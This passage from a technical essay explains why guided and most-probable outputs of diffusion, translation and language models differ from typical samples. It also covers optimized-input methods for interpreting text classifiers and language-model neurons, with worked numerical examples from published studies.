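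Bradley and Nakkiran demonstrate this with bell curves. All inputs together have a mean of 0 and a variance of 2, and those with the desired label have the same mean but a variance of 1. The variance after guidance can be calculated exactly, and it depends on the sampler. DDPM, a common sampler, adds fresh noise at every step, while another, DDIM, doesn't.

| | Formula for the variance | w = 1 | w = 5 |
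|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 2 / (w + 1) | 1 | 0.33 |
| Guided, fresh noise | (2 − 2^(2−2w)) / (2w − 1) | 1 | 0.22 |
| Guided, no fresh noise | 2^(1−w) | 1 | 0.06 |

All three agree at w = 1. At w = 5, the guided samples are less varied than they should be, and without fresh noise their variance is less than a fifth of the correct value. The two samplers behave more similarly on real images, and Bradley and Nakkiran leave open the question of why.

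Chidambaram and colleagues studied where strongly guided samples end up. In their simplest case, two classes occupy separate regions, such as the numbers from 1 to 2 and those from −2 to −1. A perfect classifier assigns every number between 1 and 2 the same probability of belonging to the positive class, so tilting doesn't change the distribution within that class. Yet they prove that strong guidance towards the positive class concentrates the samples near 2, the edge farthest from the other class. This happens because the classes overlap at the noisy stages, where being farther from the other class does raise the probability of the label.

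Two overlapping bell curves let us follow this with numbers. Suppose that the classes have means of 1 and −1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that we guide samples towards the positive class without adding fresh noise. Chidambaram and colleagues show that each sample then follows a simple equation, which with w as the total weight is

dx/ds = w − (w − 1) tanh(sx)

The variable s runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished sample), and the starting value x comes from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At w = 1, every sample moves up by 1, which gives exactly the right class. The table gives numerical solutions for larger weights, with the median and, in brackets, the range of the middle 68% of samples.

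| w | Tilted distribution | Guided samples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 (0.0 to 2.0) | 1.0 (0.0 to 2.0) |
| 4 | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.3) | 2.3 (1.8 to 2.9) |
| 10 | 1.8 (1.2 to 2.5) | 3.6 (3.1 to 4.1) |

At w = 10, the tilted distribution is still well within the class. But the median guided sample is at 3.6, and only about one class member in 190 is that high. Most of the overshoot happens early. A sample that starts at 0 reaches 2.3 by s = 0.3, when the class average at that noise level is 0.3. Guidance is strong at first because the noise hides the class. It weakens once the class is certain, but by then the sample has already overshot.

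Errors in the diffusion model make the overshoot worse. When a class has a definite edge, a strongly guided sample can move past the edge while it is still noisy and come back as the noise disappears. Whether it comes back depends on the model predicting accurately in a region that noisy training images almost never reach. Chidambaram and colleagues constructed a two-class example in which the predictions are wrong only in that region. The model's average error can be arbitrarily small, but with strong enough guidance nearly all samples get stuck there and end up outside both classes.

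An over-guided image is weak evidence about which inputs score highest on a concept, because it is neither the highest-scoring input nor a fair sample from the tilted distribution.

### What the remedies reveal

Each remedy for over-guidance changes one part of the system, so it also tests where the fault lay.

Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, guided the same kind of diffusion model with a robust classifier, trained on images with both random noise and adversarial changes. They did this because ordinary training rewards a classifier for correct answers but does not directly constrain its gradients. They include a proof that a classifier's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its accuracy.

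| Guide | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Raters saw pairs of images made with the same label and random seed, and clearly preferred those guided by the robust classifier. Ho and Salimans's worry was partly justified, since some of the ordinary classifier's guidance was wasted or harmful. But FID improved only slightly, and the images were slightly less varied than with the ordinary classifier, so unreliable gradients don't seem to be what makes guided images alike.

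In *Applying Guidance in a Limited Interval Improves Sample and Distribution Quality*, Kynkäänniemi, Aittala and colleagues (2024) found that guidance is harmful at high noise levels, largely unnecessary at low ones and useful only in between. Restricting it to the middle noise levels, without changing the networks, improved the best FID on ImageNet at 512 × 512 pixels from 1.81 to 1.40. Some of the damage must therefore come from the sampling procedure.

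The bell-curve example behaves similarly. At w = 10, leaving the extra guidance off until s = 0.3 lowers the median for the finished samples from 3.6 to 2.5. Turning it off after s = 0.7 instead lowers the median only to 3.5.

Bradley and Nakkiran's analysis suggests a different change to the sampler. They prove that, when the sampler adds fresh noise at each step and the steps are very small, guidance is equivalent to alternating between two operations. One removes noise as usual for the class, and the other makes a small random correction towards a tilted version of the current noisy distribution. With Stable Diffusion XL, a large text-to-image model, taking more correction steps tended to improve image quality, while raising the guidance scale tended to improve the match to the prompt. With enough correction steps, the images were sometimes good without any extra guidance. Guidance may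 therefore work partly by compensating for inaccurate sampling.

It may also compensate for errors in the diffusion model. Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, proposed guiding a model with a weaker copy. According to Bradley and Nakkiran, they argue that unguided sampling produces outliers, which guidance avoids. The guided prediction is

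good + w (good − bad)

where "good" and "bad" are the two models' predictions of the clean image. If both receive the same label, the difference no longer points towards the label. *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) explains that the two models should make compatible errors, meaning errors in similar directions but larger in the weaker model. Suppose the correct pixel value is 0.50, the good model predicts 0.52 and the bad one 0.56. With w = 0.5, the result is 0.52 + 0.5 × (0.52 − 0.56) = 0.50. If the bad model predicted 0.48 instead, the same formula would give 0.54 and increase the error.

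The 2025 method needs no second model because it runs the same one twice at each step, once normally and once with dropout, which randomly switches off some of its units. A stronger pull towards the class can't explain any benefit from either version, so a benefit would suggest that the method corrects errors in the diffusion model.

None of these remedies helps when the score rewards bad images. In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) guided a model towards rare members of a class by rewarding images whose internal features in a classifier were unusual. Weak guidance worked well, but strong guidance produced poor images, because badly made images are also unusual. They added a second guide, a network trained to tell real photographs from the diffusion model's samples, which restored the main features of the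 subject. The diffusion model's prior could not prevent the failure alone, partly because the model had seen few rare images and was least accurate on the kind of image the guidance pushed it towards.

### Guided planning

The same method can produce plans. In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) built a diffusion model that denoises a whole trajectory at once, where a trajectory is a sequence of situations and actions, such as a robot's movements across a room. Researchers more often train a model to predict the effects of actions, then use a separate optimizer to search for the best plan. Janner and colleagues note that learned models may be poorly suited to such optimizers. A likely reason is that the optimizer finds plans for which the model's predictions are too favourable, much as gradient ascent finds fooling images.

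With a diffusion model, sampling and planning become almost the same operation. A classifier can guide the trajectory towards a desired outcome, or an estimate J of the total reward can take the classifier's place. The target is then a tilted distribution over trajectories τ, proportional to

p(τ) exp(wJ(τ))

Janner and colleagues report that the approach was effective on tasks that required planning far ahead or adapting to new goals.

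The results on images suggest that strong guidance could make plans unrealistic too, but they don't show how strong it would have to be. Suppose a robot in the training data never moves more than 10 cm per step, and the guide rewards early arrival. Strong guidance could produce a plan with 15 cm steps, which the robot can't carry out. Unlike with images, nobody has to judge whether a plan looks realistic, because the robot can try it. The guidance is too strong if the predicted reward keeps rising with w while the reward the robot actually obtains falls.

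## Why are a generative model's most probable outputs unlike its typical ones?

Guidance combines a generative model with a score, but we can also leave out the score and look for the model's mode, its most probable output. For models of text and images, the mode is often an output that sampling almost never produces, such as an empty translation or a blank picture.

### A biased coin and an image of static

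Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and we flip it 1,000 times. Heads is the likelier result of every flip, so the most probable sequence is 1,000 heads. Its probability is

0.6^1000 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻²²²

A particular sequence of 600 heads and 400 tails has a probability of

0.6^600 × 0.4^400 ≈ 5.2 × 10⁻²⁹³

which is lower by a factor of about 2.7 × 10⁷⁰. But there are about 5 × 10²⁹⁰ sequences with 600 heads, and only one with 1,000. As a result, 95% of samples have between 570 and 630 heads, and nobody will ever see the most probable sequence.

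Nearly all samples fall in the typical set, which information theorists define by how probable the outputs are. For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, −ln p averages 0.673 nats per flip, and a sequence is typical if its own value per flip is close to that average. The value for all heads is 0.511, so that sequence is too probable to be in the typical set.

Continuous values behave similarly, as with the bell curve in 1,000 dimensions. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values. Suppose each value independently follows a bell curve with a mean of 0, which stands for mid-grey, and a standard deviation of 1. Samples are then pure static, like the noise from which a diffusion model starts. The density of an image at distance r from plain grey is proportional to

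exp(−r²/2)

so the mode is plain grey. But samples lie about √196,608 ≈ 443 from it, and 95% of them are within 1.4 of that distance. The density at the mode is e^98,304 times higher than at a typical sample, but there is far too little room near the mode for samples to land there. The room at distance r grows as r^196,607, so there is 2^196,607 times as much of it at 443 as at half that distance. The most probable image of static therefore contains no static.

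### Empty translations

A translation model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, as a language model does, but also takes account of the source sentence. A special token ends the translation. The probability of a whole translation is the product of its tokens' probabilities. There are too many possible translations to check them all, so programs normally use beam search, which extends several partial translations at once and keeps only the most probable.

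Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to identify the true mode. Each new token multiplies the probability by a number below one, so a partial translation can only become less probable as it grows. Once the search has a complete translation, it can discard every partial one that is already less probable. They applied this method to an English-to-German model on 2,169 sentences. BLEU, in the table, measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

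| Search | BLEU | Missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next token | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 partial translations | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Ordinary search worked well only because it usually failed to find the most probable translation. A larger and more accurate model still assigned the highest probability to an empty translation for 25.8% of sentences.

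Suppose a model gives each of the 20 tokens in a good translation a probability of 70%. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.7^20, or about 0.0008. If the model gives the empty translation a probability of 0.001, the empty translation is more probable than the good one, although it would appear in only one sample in 1,000. The problem is worse for longer sentences, and Stahlberg and Byrne found that the empty translation was the most probable output for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens.

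They attributed this to the model's bias towards short translations. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many were still much too short. When they required the same length as the human translation, exact search scored slightly better than beam search (37.9 against 37.0, on the roughly half of sentences where exact search was feasible). High probability was therefore a good guide to quality among translations of the right length.

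### Whether a bad mode is a model error

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that the fault lies mainly in searching for the most probable translation. They trained models to translate between English and German, Sinhala or Nepali, and drew 1,000 samples for each sentence. On text like the training data, 7% to 29% of sentences, depending on the languages, had at least one empty translation among their samples, and those sentences had only 1.2 on average. Overall, about one sample in 3,000 to 12,000 was empty. The samples mostly matched human translations in length and word frequencies, while beam search produced translations that were too short.

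Eikema and Aziz also found that probability was spread very thinly across translations. For 37% of the English sentences they translated into German, all 1,000 sampled translations were different. They concluded that the most probable translation has so little probability that it is essentially arbitrary, and that researchers should judge a model by its whole distribution.

However, a single sample was usually a worse translation than the beam search output. Eikema and Aziz therefore tested minimum Bayes risk decoding, drawing 30 samples and choosing the one most similar, on average, to all of them. They measured both this similarity and the quality of the final translations with METEOR, another measure of overlap between translations.

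| Method | Text like the training data | Other text |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 29.4 | 28.6 |
| One random sample | 25.9 | 22.4 |
| Sample most similar to the others | 30.2 | 28.8 |

This method still maximizes a score, but an empty translation scores badly because it is unlike nearly all the other samples. On other text, the method did better than beam search for Sinhala and Nepali but worse for German, a difference the averages don't show.

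The thin spread of probability across many outputs doesn't fully explain why the mode is bad. If a million translations were all good and equally probable, the mode would be arbitrary but still good. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) agrees with Eikema and Aziz that a model should be judged by its whole distribution, but looks for a different cause of bad modes.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, propose such a cause. Suppose there are N good outputs, all equally probable, but a share ε of the training data comes from K bad outputs instead. Even a perfectly trained model has a bad mode if

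ε / K > (1 − ε) / N

Suppose a sentence has 20 equally likely good translations and 10 equally likely bad ones. The most probable translation is bad only if more than a third of the data is bad. But a scientific paper might have 2^100 possible good abstracts, and then 10 bad ones need a share of only 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion were bad, the most probable abstract would be bad, but a sampled one almost never would be.

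Other kinds of noise harm the samples instead, making them worse than the mode. Yoshida and colleagues imagine a model of 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of being misspelled. Samples contain ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 has none. (They give this probability as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, but that is the chance that every word is misspelled.) The mode has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be spelled correctly than not.

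Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on larger models. For LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, the most probable output was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions trained further on instructions and full responses, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. Most of LLaMA's non-empty modes were answers to factual questions with a single correct answer. This fits the explanation, because the probability for such questions is split among few good outputs.

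In Yoshida and colleagues' translation model, the probability of an empty translation fell as the source sentence got longer, yet the most probable translation was empty more often. The number of reasonable translations had evidently grown faster than the probability of an empty one had fallen. When they searched for the most probable output of a fixed length, up to 12 tokens, the translations and stories were nearly always fluent as long as the length allowed a full sentence. This suggests that a few bad outputs had been only slightly more probable than good ones. But fixing the length wouldn't solve every problem, because LLaMA's most probable output often repeated the instruction.

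Both sides of the dispute can be partly right. If an empty translation should have zero probability, a model that gives it one chance in 3,000 is wrong. But this small error is enough to make the empty translation the mode, and we can learn almost nothing from the mode about the other 2,999 samples.

### Repetition in language models

For longer texts, an approximate search for the mode often finds repetitive text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) used beam search to continue passages with the language model GPT-2. The text often repeated one phrase until it reached the length limit. They found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it appears. In one example, when the search kept 64 or more partial texts, GPT-2 stopped immediately, much like a translation model whose most probable output is empty.

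Suppose each further token in a loop has a probability of 99% once the loop has started. The probability of another 200 tokens of the loop is then about 13%. If each token of a normal text has a probability of 20%, the probability of 200 of them is about 10⁻¹⁴⁰. Normal text contains informative and surprising words, which make any particular passage very improbable.

Sampling from GPT-2's full distribution caused a different problem, incoherent text. Holtzman and colleagues attribute this to tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens whose individual probabilities are low but whose total probability is too high. If that total is 2% at each step, a 200-token passage contains four such tokens on average. Even a model's typical outputs can therefore differ from typical human writing. Their solution, nucleus sampling, removes the least probable tokens at each step and samples from the rest.

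Researchers also disagree about the cause of repetition. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (2023) describes several explanations, some of which attribute it to training and others to the search. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues argue that standard training gives repeated phrases too much probability. When they penalized such phrases during training, beam search produced less repetitive text. The improvement didn't require a different search, which suggests that some repetition comes from errors in the model.

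Newer models have similar problems. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested several open reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, on competition mathematics at different temperatures. The program divides the logits by the temperature before sampling. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most probable next token, which doesn't necessarily lead to the most probable whole text. Pipis and colleagues counted a response as a loop if it contained the same 30-token phrase at least 20 times.

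All the reasoning models that Pipis and colleagues tested looped at low temperatures. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its responses at temperature 0, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. A perfect imitation would loop no more often than the original, so Pipis and colleagues identify errors in learning as a key cause.

They describe one way such errors lead to loops. Suppose the larger model takes the correct next step 70% of the time and restates a known fact 30% of the time. If the smaller model can't distinguish the correct step from four others, it spreads the 70% over five options, giving each 14%. Restating the fact is now the most probable option. Always picking the most probable option turns the smaller model's weakness into a complete failure, because the program never makes progress, whereas sampling would restate the fact only 30%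 of the time.

Higher temperatures removed most of the loops, but the small model's responses were still longer than the large model's. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid loops.

### Blank, blurry and cartoon-like images

In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) looked for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest density. They ran an ordinary sampler down to a chosen noise level, then stopped adding fresh noise at each step but kept the denoising that normally balances it at full strength.

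If the training images followed a bell curve, this procedure would lead almost exactly to the most probable clean image for the noisy one it started from. For real images it is only an approximation, but an exact method would take roughly 400,000 times as much computation per step for images of 256 × 256 pixels. On small photographs, the procedure still always found images with higher probability density than any of the 512 ordinary samples that Karczewski and colleagues drew for comparison.

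The next table gives density in bits per pixel value. Lower numbers mean higher density, and a difference of one bit means a factor of two for every value in the image.

| Training images | Ordinary samples | Densest images found |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, 256 × 256 pixels | 1.01 | −4.01 |
| Churches, 256 × 256 pixels | 0.77 | −1.15 |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 3.16 | −2.74 |

For faces, the difference was 5.02 bits for each of 196,608 values, so the densest images had a density about 2^987,000 times higher. But they didn't look like photographs. Stopping the fresh noise early gave blank images, stopping it at a middle stage gave cartoon-like drawings, and stopping it late gave blurry pictures. The datasets contained no cartoons. Stable Diffusion 2.1 gave similar results, but its training images came from the web and would have included drawings.

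Karczewski and colleagues then blurred real photographs of faces and found that blurring always raised the density. Across 1,344 sharp and blurred images, density had a 97% correlation with how small the compressed file was. The blurring probably strengthened this correlation, because it changed both density and file size. A later paper, *Devil is in the Details* (Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg, 2025), reports a correlation of up to 84% between density and file size for another model.

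They explain the link by the number of ways an image could vary locally. A detailed picture of grass has many close variants with differently arranged blades, and the probability is divided among them. A flat green area has few variants. Suppose that pixel values vary by 0.1 around their expected values in detailed images but by only 0.01 in smooth ones. The peak density is then 10 times higher per value for smooth images, or 10^196,608 times higher across an image's 196,608 values. Smooth images would have the highest density even if only one image in a trillion were smooth, for the same reason that a few bad abstracts can outrank the good ones.

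A model's most probable images can look like cartoons even if its training data contained none. If the model treats fine detail as random variation around a simpler picture, removing the variation leaves outlines and flat colours, just as the most probable image of static is plain grey. The model's density estimates could also be wrong for such unusual images, and ordinary samples would hardly reveal the error because they never come near these images.

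Very low density isn't desirable either, because it can mean a broken image. Ordinary samples aren't always good, so some guidance can help. *Momentum Guidance* (2026) notes that images from current models often look blurry without it, probably because the models average over several plausible details.

### How the mode depends on the coordinates

A density is an amount of probability per unit of space, so it changes when we measure the space differently. Suppose the logarithm of the brightness of street lamps follows a bell curve centred on ln 100, with a standard deviation of 1. On the logarithmic scale, the most probable brightness is 100. On the ordinary scale it is 37, and only 16% of lamps are dimmer than that. If x is the brightness and z its logarithm, the two densities are related by

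p(x) = p(z) / |dx/dz|

A step of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale covers about 4 units of brightness near 37, but about 10 units near 100. The same probability is therefore spread over fewer units of brightness at the dim end. The lamps themselves are the same, so the chance of drawing one between 50 and 60 is the same on either scale.

Changing the coordinates can change which output is the mode, but it doesn't affect sampling. The same is true of the tilted distribution. Each text sequence has a definite probability, so text doesn't have this problem, but its mode still depends on what we count as one output. If we counted all correct translations as a single output, that output would probably be more likely than the empty translation.

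The most probable input to a face generator needn't produce the most probable image. A GAN's inputs, called latent vectors, are usually drawn from a bell curve that peaks at zero. The zero vector is therefore the most probable input, but it isn't typical, because vectors of 512 numbers mostly lie at a distance of about 23 from it. Yet generators tend to produce an ordinary face from it, or from the average of the intermediate vectors that some generators compute from their inputs. In StyleGAN, a face generator from 2018, shrinking these intermediate vectors towards their average turned every face into much the same "mean" face. This is probably because the image changes smoothly with the vector, so moving towards the centre removes what is distinctive about each face.

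The density in pixel space also depends on how much the generator stretches or compresses the latent space, so it can peak somewhere else. A GAN has no properly defined pixel density, because its 512 latent numbers can reach only a thin surface within the 196,608 dimensions of an image. Diffusion models define one, and the images with the highest known density are blank, blurry or cartoon-like.

Choosing an image by its latent coordinates doesn't guarantee that it will be ordinary. Diffusion models can turn a latent vector into an image without adding fresh noise. In a 2025 study, Karczewski and colleagues shrank such vectors slightly towards zero. The image's probability density rose for 97% of the vectors in one model and for all those tested in another, and images lost detail as the vectors shrank. In the example of pure static, the zero vector would give plain grey, which is also the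 mode in pixel space.

Sehwag and colleagues measured rarity by a classifier's internal features, which are another set of coordinates. They chose these features because their diffusion model's likelihoods disagreed with human judgement and with several other measures of rarity, whereas distances between such features match human perception better.

A strange mode is no evidence that a model has learned the wrong concept. The model of the coin was perfect, but its mode had no tails. A change of coordinates can also make a mode stranger without changing what the model has learned. Comparing samples with real data, as Eikema and Aziz did, is a much better test.

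This defence applies to probability densities but not to concept scores. A score isn't measured per unit of space, so the image with the highest "starfish" score is the same in any coordinates. If that image looks like static, the classifier has still given it a high score.

### Optimizing 3D objects

Text-to-3D programs can run into the problem with modes while trying to make something useful. DreamFusion, which Poole, Jain and colleagues introduced in 2022, creates a 3D object from a phrase with a diffusion model trained only on flat images. The program starts with a rough object and renders a picture of it from a random angle. It adds noise ε to the picture, and the diffusion model predicts the noise from the result. The program then changes the object to move the picture in the direction

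ε − ε̂

where ε̂ is the predicted noise, and repeats this from many angles. The objects matched their phrases but tended to have saturated colours and overly smooth surfaces, and repeated runs gave similar results.

The static example shows why this method behaves like a search for the mode. Suppose that the diffusion model has learned pure static perfectly and that we optimize a picture x directly. With noise of standard deviation σ, the average direction of change is

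−σx / (1 + σ²)

which always points towards plain grey. The picture stops changing only when all the static is gone, whatever it looked like at first. DreamFusion also used a guidance scale of 100, far above the usual range for images, so strong guidance was probably responsible for some of the saturation.

ProlificDreamer (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) approximates sampling instead of searching for one best object. It can optimize several objects at once, and it trains a second noise predictor on pictures of the current objects. This second network's prediction replaces ε in the formula. If the pictures are too similar or too smooth, the difference between the two predictions pushes them apart. When the pictures have the same distribution as the diffusion model's images, the predictions cancel and the push stops, so in the static example the pictures would keep their static. The method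 produced more detailed objects with more natural colours at a guidance scale of 7.5, which is common for images, though the lower scale may account for part of the improvement.

Another common fault is an animal with a face on several sides. The diffusion model scores one picture at a time, and photographs of animals usually show the face. Adding a face can therefore make each view more probable, even though an animal with several faces is very improbable. DreamFusion added words such as "back view" to the prompt to reduce this problem. Sampling alone wouldn't necessarily solve it, because most samples for "a dog" show a face too.

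## What do optimized inputs show about text classifiers, language models and reward models?

Text is harder to optimize than images because it can't change gradually. A search can make a pixel 1% brighter, but there is no word 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". Researchers have still found ways to search for text that maximizes a score. For reward models, which score an answer by predicting how much people would like it, they have also checked every possible one-token answer.

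### Searching over tokens

A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 2.4 × 10⁵⁶ possible 12-token prompts, too many for any program to try. The model turns each token into a vector, and the score has a gradient with respect to that vector. But almost no point between two tokens' vectors corresponds to any text.

Relaxation methods search through these in-between points anyway, or through weighted mixtures of tokens. At the end they replace each result with the nearest real token, which can undo much of the gain. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports that earlier attempts of this kind failed on BERT, a language model from 2018, and had only moderate success on smaller models.

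The other family, token-swap search, always works with real text. It uses the gradient to guess which replacement tokens would raise the score, runs the model on some of them, keeps the best and repeats. The guesses are rough because a gradient describes small changes and replacing a token is a large one. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) tested these guesses on sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. Tokens near the top of the gradient's shortlist were hardly more likely to improve the score than those near the bottom, although they produced more of the largest improvements.

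The result also depends heavily on chance. When Cardoso and colleagues ran the same search several times from the same prompt, the gap between the highest and lowest final activations was typically 20% of the feature's highest activation on ordinary text. A single optimized prompt is therefore weak evidence about what maximizes a feature. By contrast, most of the random starts that Erhan and colleagues tried on small image networks led to roughly the same pattern.

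### Questions reduced to one or two words

A simpler search only deletes words. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, repeatedly removed the least important word from a classifier's input for as long as the classifier's answer stayed the same. They defined the importance of a word xᵢ as the drop in confidence when it is missing,

f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

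where f is the probability that the network gives to its original answer y. This search doesn't try to raise the score. It looks for the shortest input that keeps the answer.

One network answered questions by selecting words from a paragraph. Given a paragraph about Nikola Tesla and the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", it correctly chose "Colorado Springs experiments" with a confidence of 0.78. After Feng and colleagues cut the question down to the word "did", it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

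They then gave full and reduced questions to different groups of people, using 200 examples per task that the networks had answered correctly. The table also shows the results after they retrained the networks to be uncertain about reduced questions and repeated the deletion search. For paragraphs, accuracy includes partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

| | Questions about a paragraph | Questions about a picture |
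|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy, full question | 81% | 76% |
| Average words left after reduction | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| People's accuracy, reduced question | 32% | 41% |
| Average words left, retrained network | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| People's accuracy, retrained network's reduced question | 52% | 52% |

In a third task, the network judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. People's accuracy fell from 76% to 28% when the sentence followed, but only from 55% to 53% when it did neither.

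The network's answer to "did" may be reasonable, since some paragraphs contain only a few things that anyone would ask about, but its confidence is too high. Every question in the training data had an answer in its paragraph, so training never rewarded low confidence. The same gap in training makes image classifiers confident about fooling images.

The problem also appears across networks. Feng and colleagues gave 150 reduced sentences made for one network to a second network with a different design, and the second network gave the same answer 81% of the time. Retraining helped more than it did with the MNIST fooling images. A new search on the retrained network produced more sensible questions, and accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed. Retraining on questions with randomly deleted words didn't help.

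### Top sentences that change with the dataset

To find out what a neuron in a language model responds to, researchers usually collect the sentences that activate it most. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed that the answer can depend on where the sentences come from. For neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, those from a set of Wikipedia passages described events and began with a date, and those from a sample of novels described characters taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

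Bolukbasi and colleagues had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them which sets were random and which contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron or direction. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But they found one in 82% of the sets for random directions in BERT's activations, though there was no reason to think these directions represented concepts. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

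To see why this happens, suppose each sentence is a point on a map, with sentences on similar topics close together and each dataset covering a different region. The ten northernmost points in a region will tend to be near one another, so they will often share a topic. The ten northernmost points in another region may share a different topic. The same would happen with the easternmost points. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that BERT's activations have this structure. Similar sentences clustered together, and a simple classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from.

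They also found directions along which particular words became steadily more or less common, in some cases across several datasets. So a pattern in the top sentences may reflect a real concept, but the pattern alone isn't enough to show that it does. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion is less likely for neurons that predict a particular next token, especially when the sentences come from a diverse collection. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if such a neuron reached its maximum only in one kind of text.

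### Prompts that are both strong and fluent

An optimized prompt doesn't depend on a dataset in this way, but without any constraint it is usually gibberish. Thompson and colleagues therefore added a penalty for improbable text. For a prompt t of n tokens, they maximized

L(t) = f(t) − (λ/n) Σ −ln p(tᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here f(t) is the activation of the chosen neuron or feature, and p is the probability that a language model gives to each token. The penalty is λ times the average surprise per token, in nats. Multiplying the whole expression by n/λ gives

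ln p(t) + (n/λ) f(t)

so the best prompt is the mode of a tilted distribution with β = n/λ. Thompson and colleagues used prompts of 12 tokens and values of λ from 0.1 to 10, which correspond to values of β from 120 down to 1.2. Fixing the length also rules out the empty text that is often a language model's mode.

No single λ suits every neuron, so the search keeps eight prompts at once, each with its own λ. In each round, it makes many copies of every prompt, each with one token swapped, then selects the best candidate for each λ. This produces prompts ranging from fluent ones with moderate activations to strange ones with high activations.

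Thompson and colleagues first searched for prompts that would make Pythia-12B, an open language model, predict "dog" as the next token. They banned "dog" from the prompt because the search otherwise often repeated it. One fairly fluent prompt, "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", gave "dog" a logit 0.97 higher than any other token's. The largest margin, 4.62, came from a prompt that began with "canine" and continued with fragments of words and code.

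One neuron, which responded to phrases that introduce examples, was studied in more detail by running the search 60 times. In the table, ordinary 12-token passages average 3.7 nats of surprise per token, and about 95% of them should be below 6.

| Part of the prompt | Surprise per token | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 3.5 | 7.3 |
| "ie example, if" | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| "For exampl," | 6.9 | 8.1 |
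| "for EX'd example" | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| "example," after garbled text | 8.2 | 10.2 |

The neuron also responded to the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple", which someone would otherwise have to scan a very large dataset to find. Prompts that combined several such phrases, such as "ie for example", activated it especially strongly. Like the repeated motifs in fooling images, these combinations are rare in ordinary data but raise the score. The concept is still recognizable because, unlike static, the prompts contain a word that people can connect to the neuron's ordinary behaviour.

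Thompson and colleagues compared the optimized prompts with the 64 strongest examples from 500 million tokens of ordinary text. At a surprise of about 4 nats, the optimized prompts had activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than those examples, and less fluent prompts had even higher activations. For random directions in the model's activations, optimization also beat a search through 100 million tokens of text, but only when it could use improbable prompts. When surprise had to stay below 6 nats, the dataset examples did slightly better.

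The highest activations also didn't fully show what a neuron responds to. The "example" neuron responded almost only to example phrases at activations above 5, but many unrelated prompts produced activations up to 5. A second neuron remained hard to interpret even at its highest activations. The search often failed. Across the 60 runs, the best activation for the "example" neuron ranged from 2.4 to 10.2, so someone who ran the search once might have missed the concept.

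### Fluency and clarity

Thompson and colleagues suggested applying their method to sparse autoencoder features, and later researchers did. *ContextBench* (2025) provides a standard test for comparing methods of writing fluent text that activates a feature, using 205 features from Gemma and Llama models. According to Cardoso and colleagues, *ContextBench* also proposes two improvements to the search. In one, a language model regularly suggests new versions of the prompts. In the other, the program keeps the tokens that activate the feature most and has a second model rewrite the text around them.

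Cardoso and colleagues questioned whether fluency was needed. Their method, ADAPT, builds initial prompts from likely next tokens, then swaps tokens while keeping the prompts in separate groups so that they don't all become similar. On 486 features, it reached a higher activation than an ordinary token-swap search 70% of the time and than Thompson and colleagues' method 79% of the time.

Three raters then judged how clearly prompts for 60 features showed what each feature responds to. For the ordinary search, which had no fluency penalty, prompts with higher activations tended to be clearer (correlation 0.65). Adding a fluency penalty made no significant difference to clarity, and stronger penalties lowered the activations. ADAPT's prompts were clearer than those from the ordinary search, with or without the penalty.

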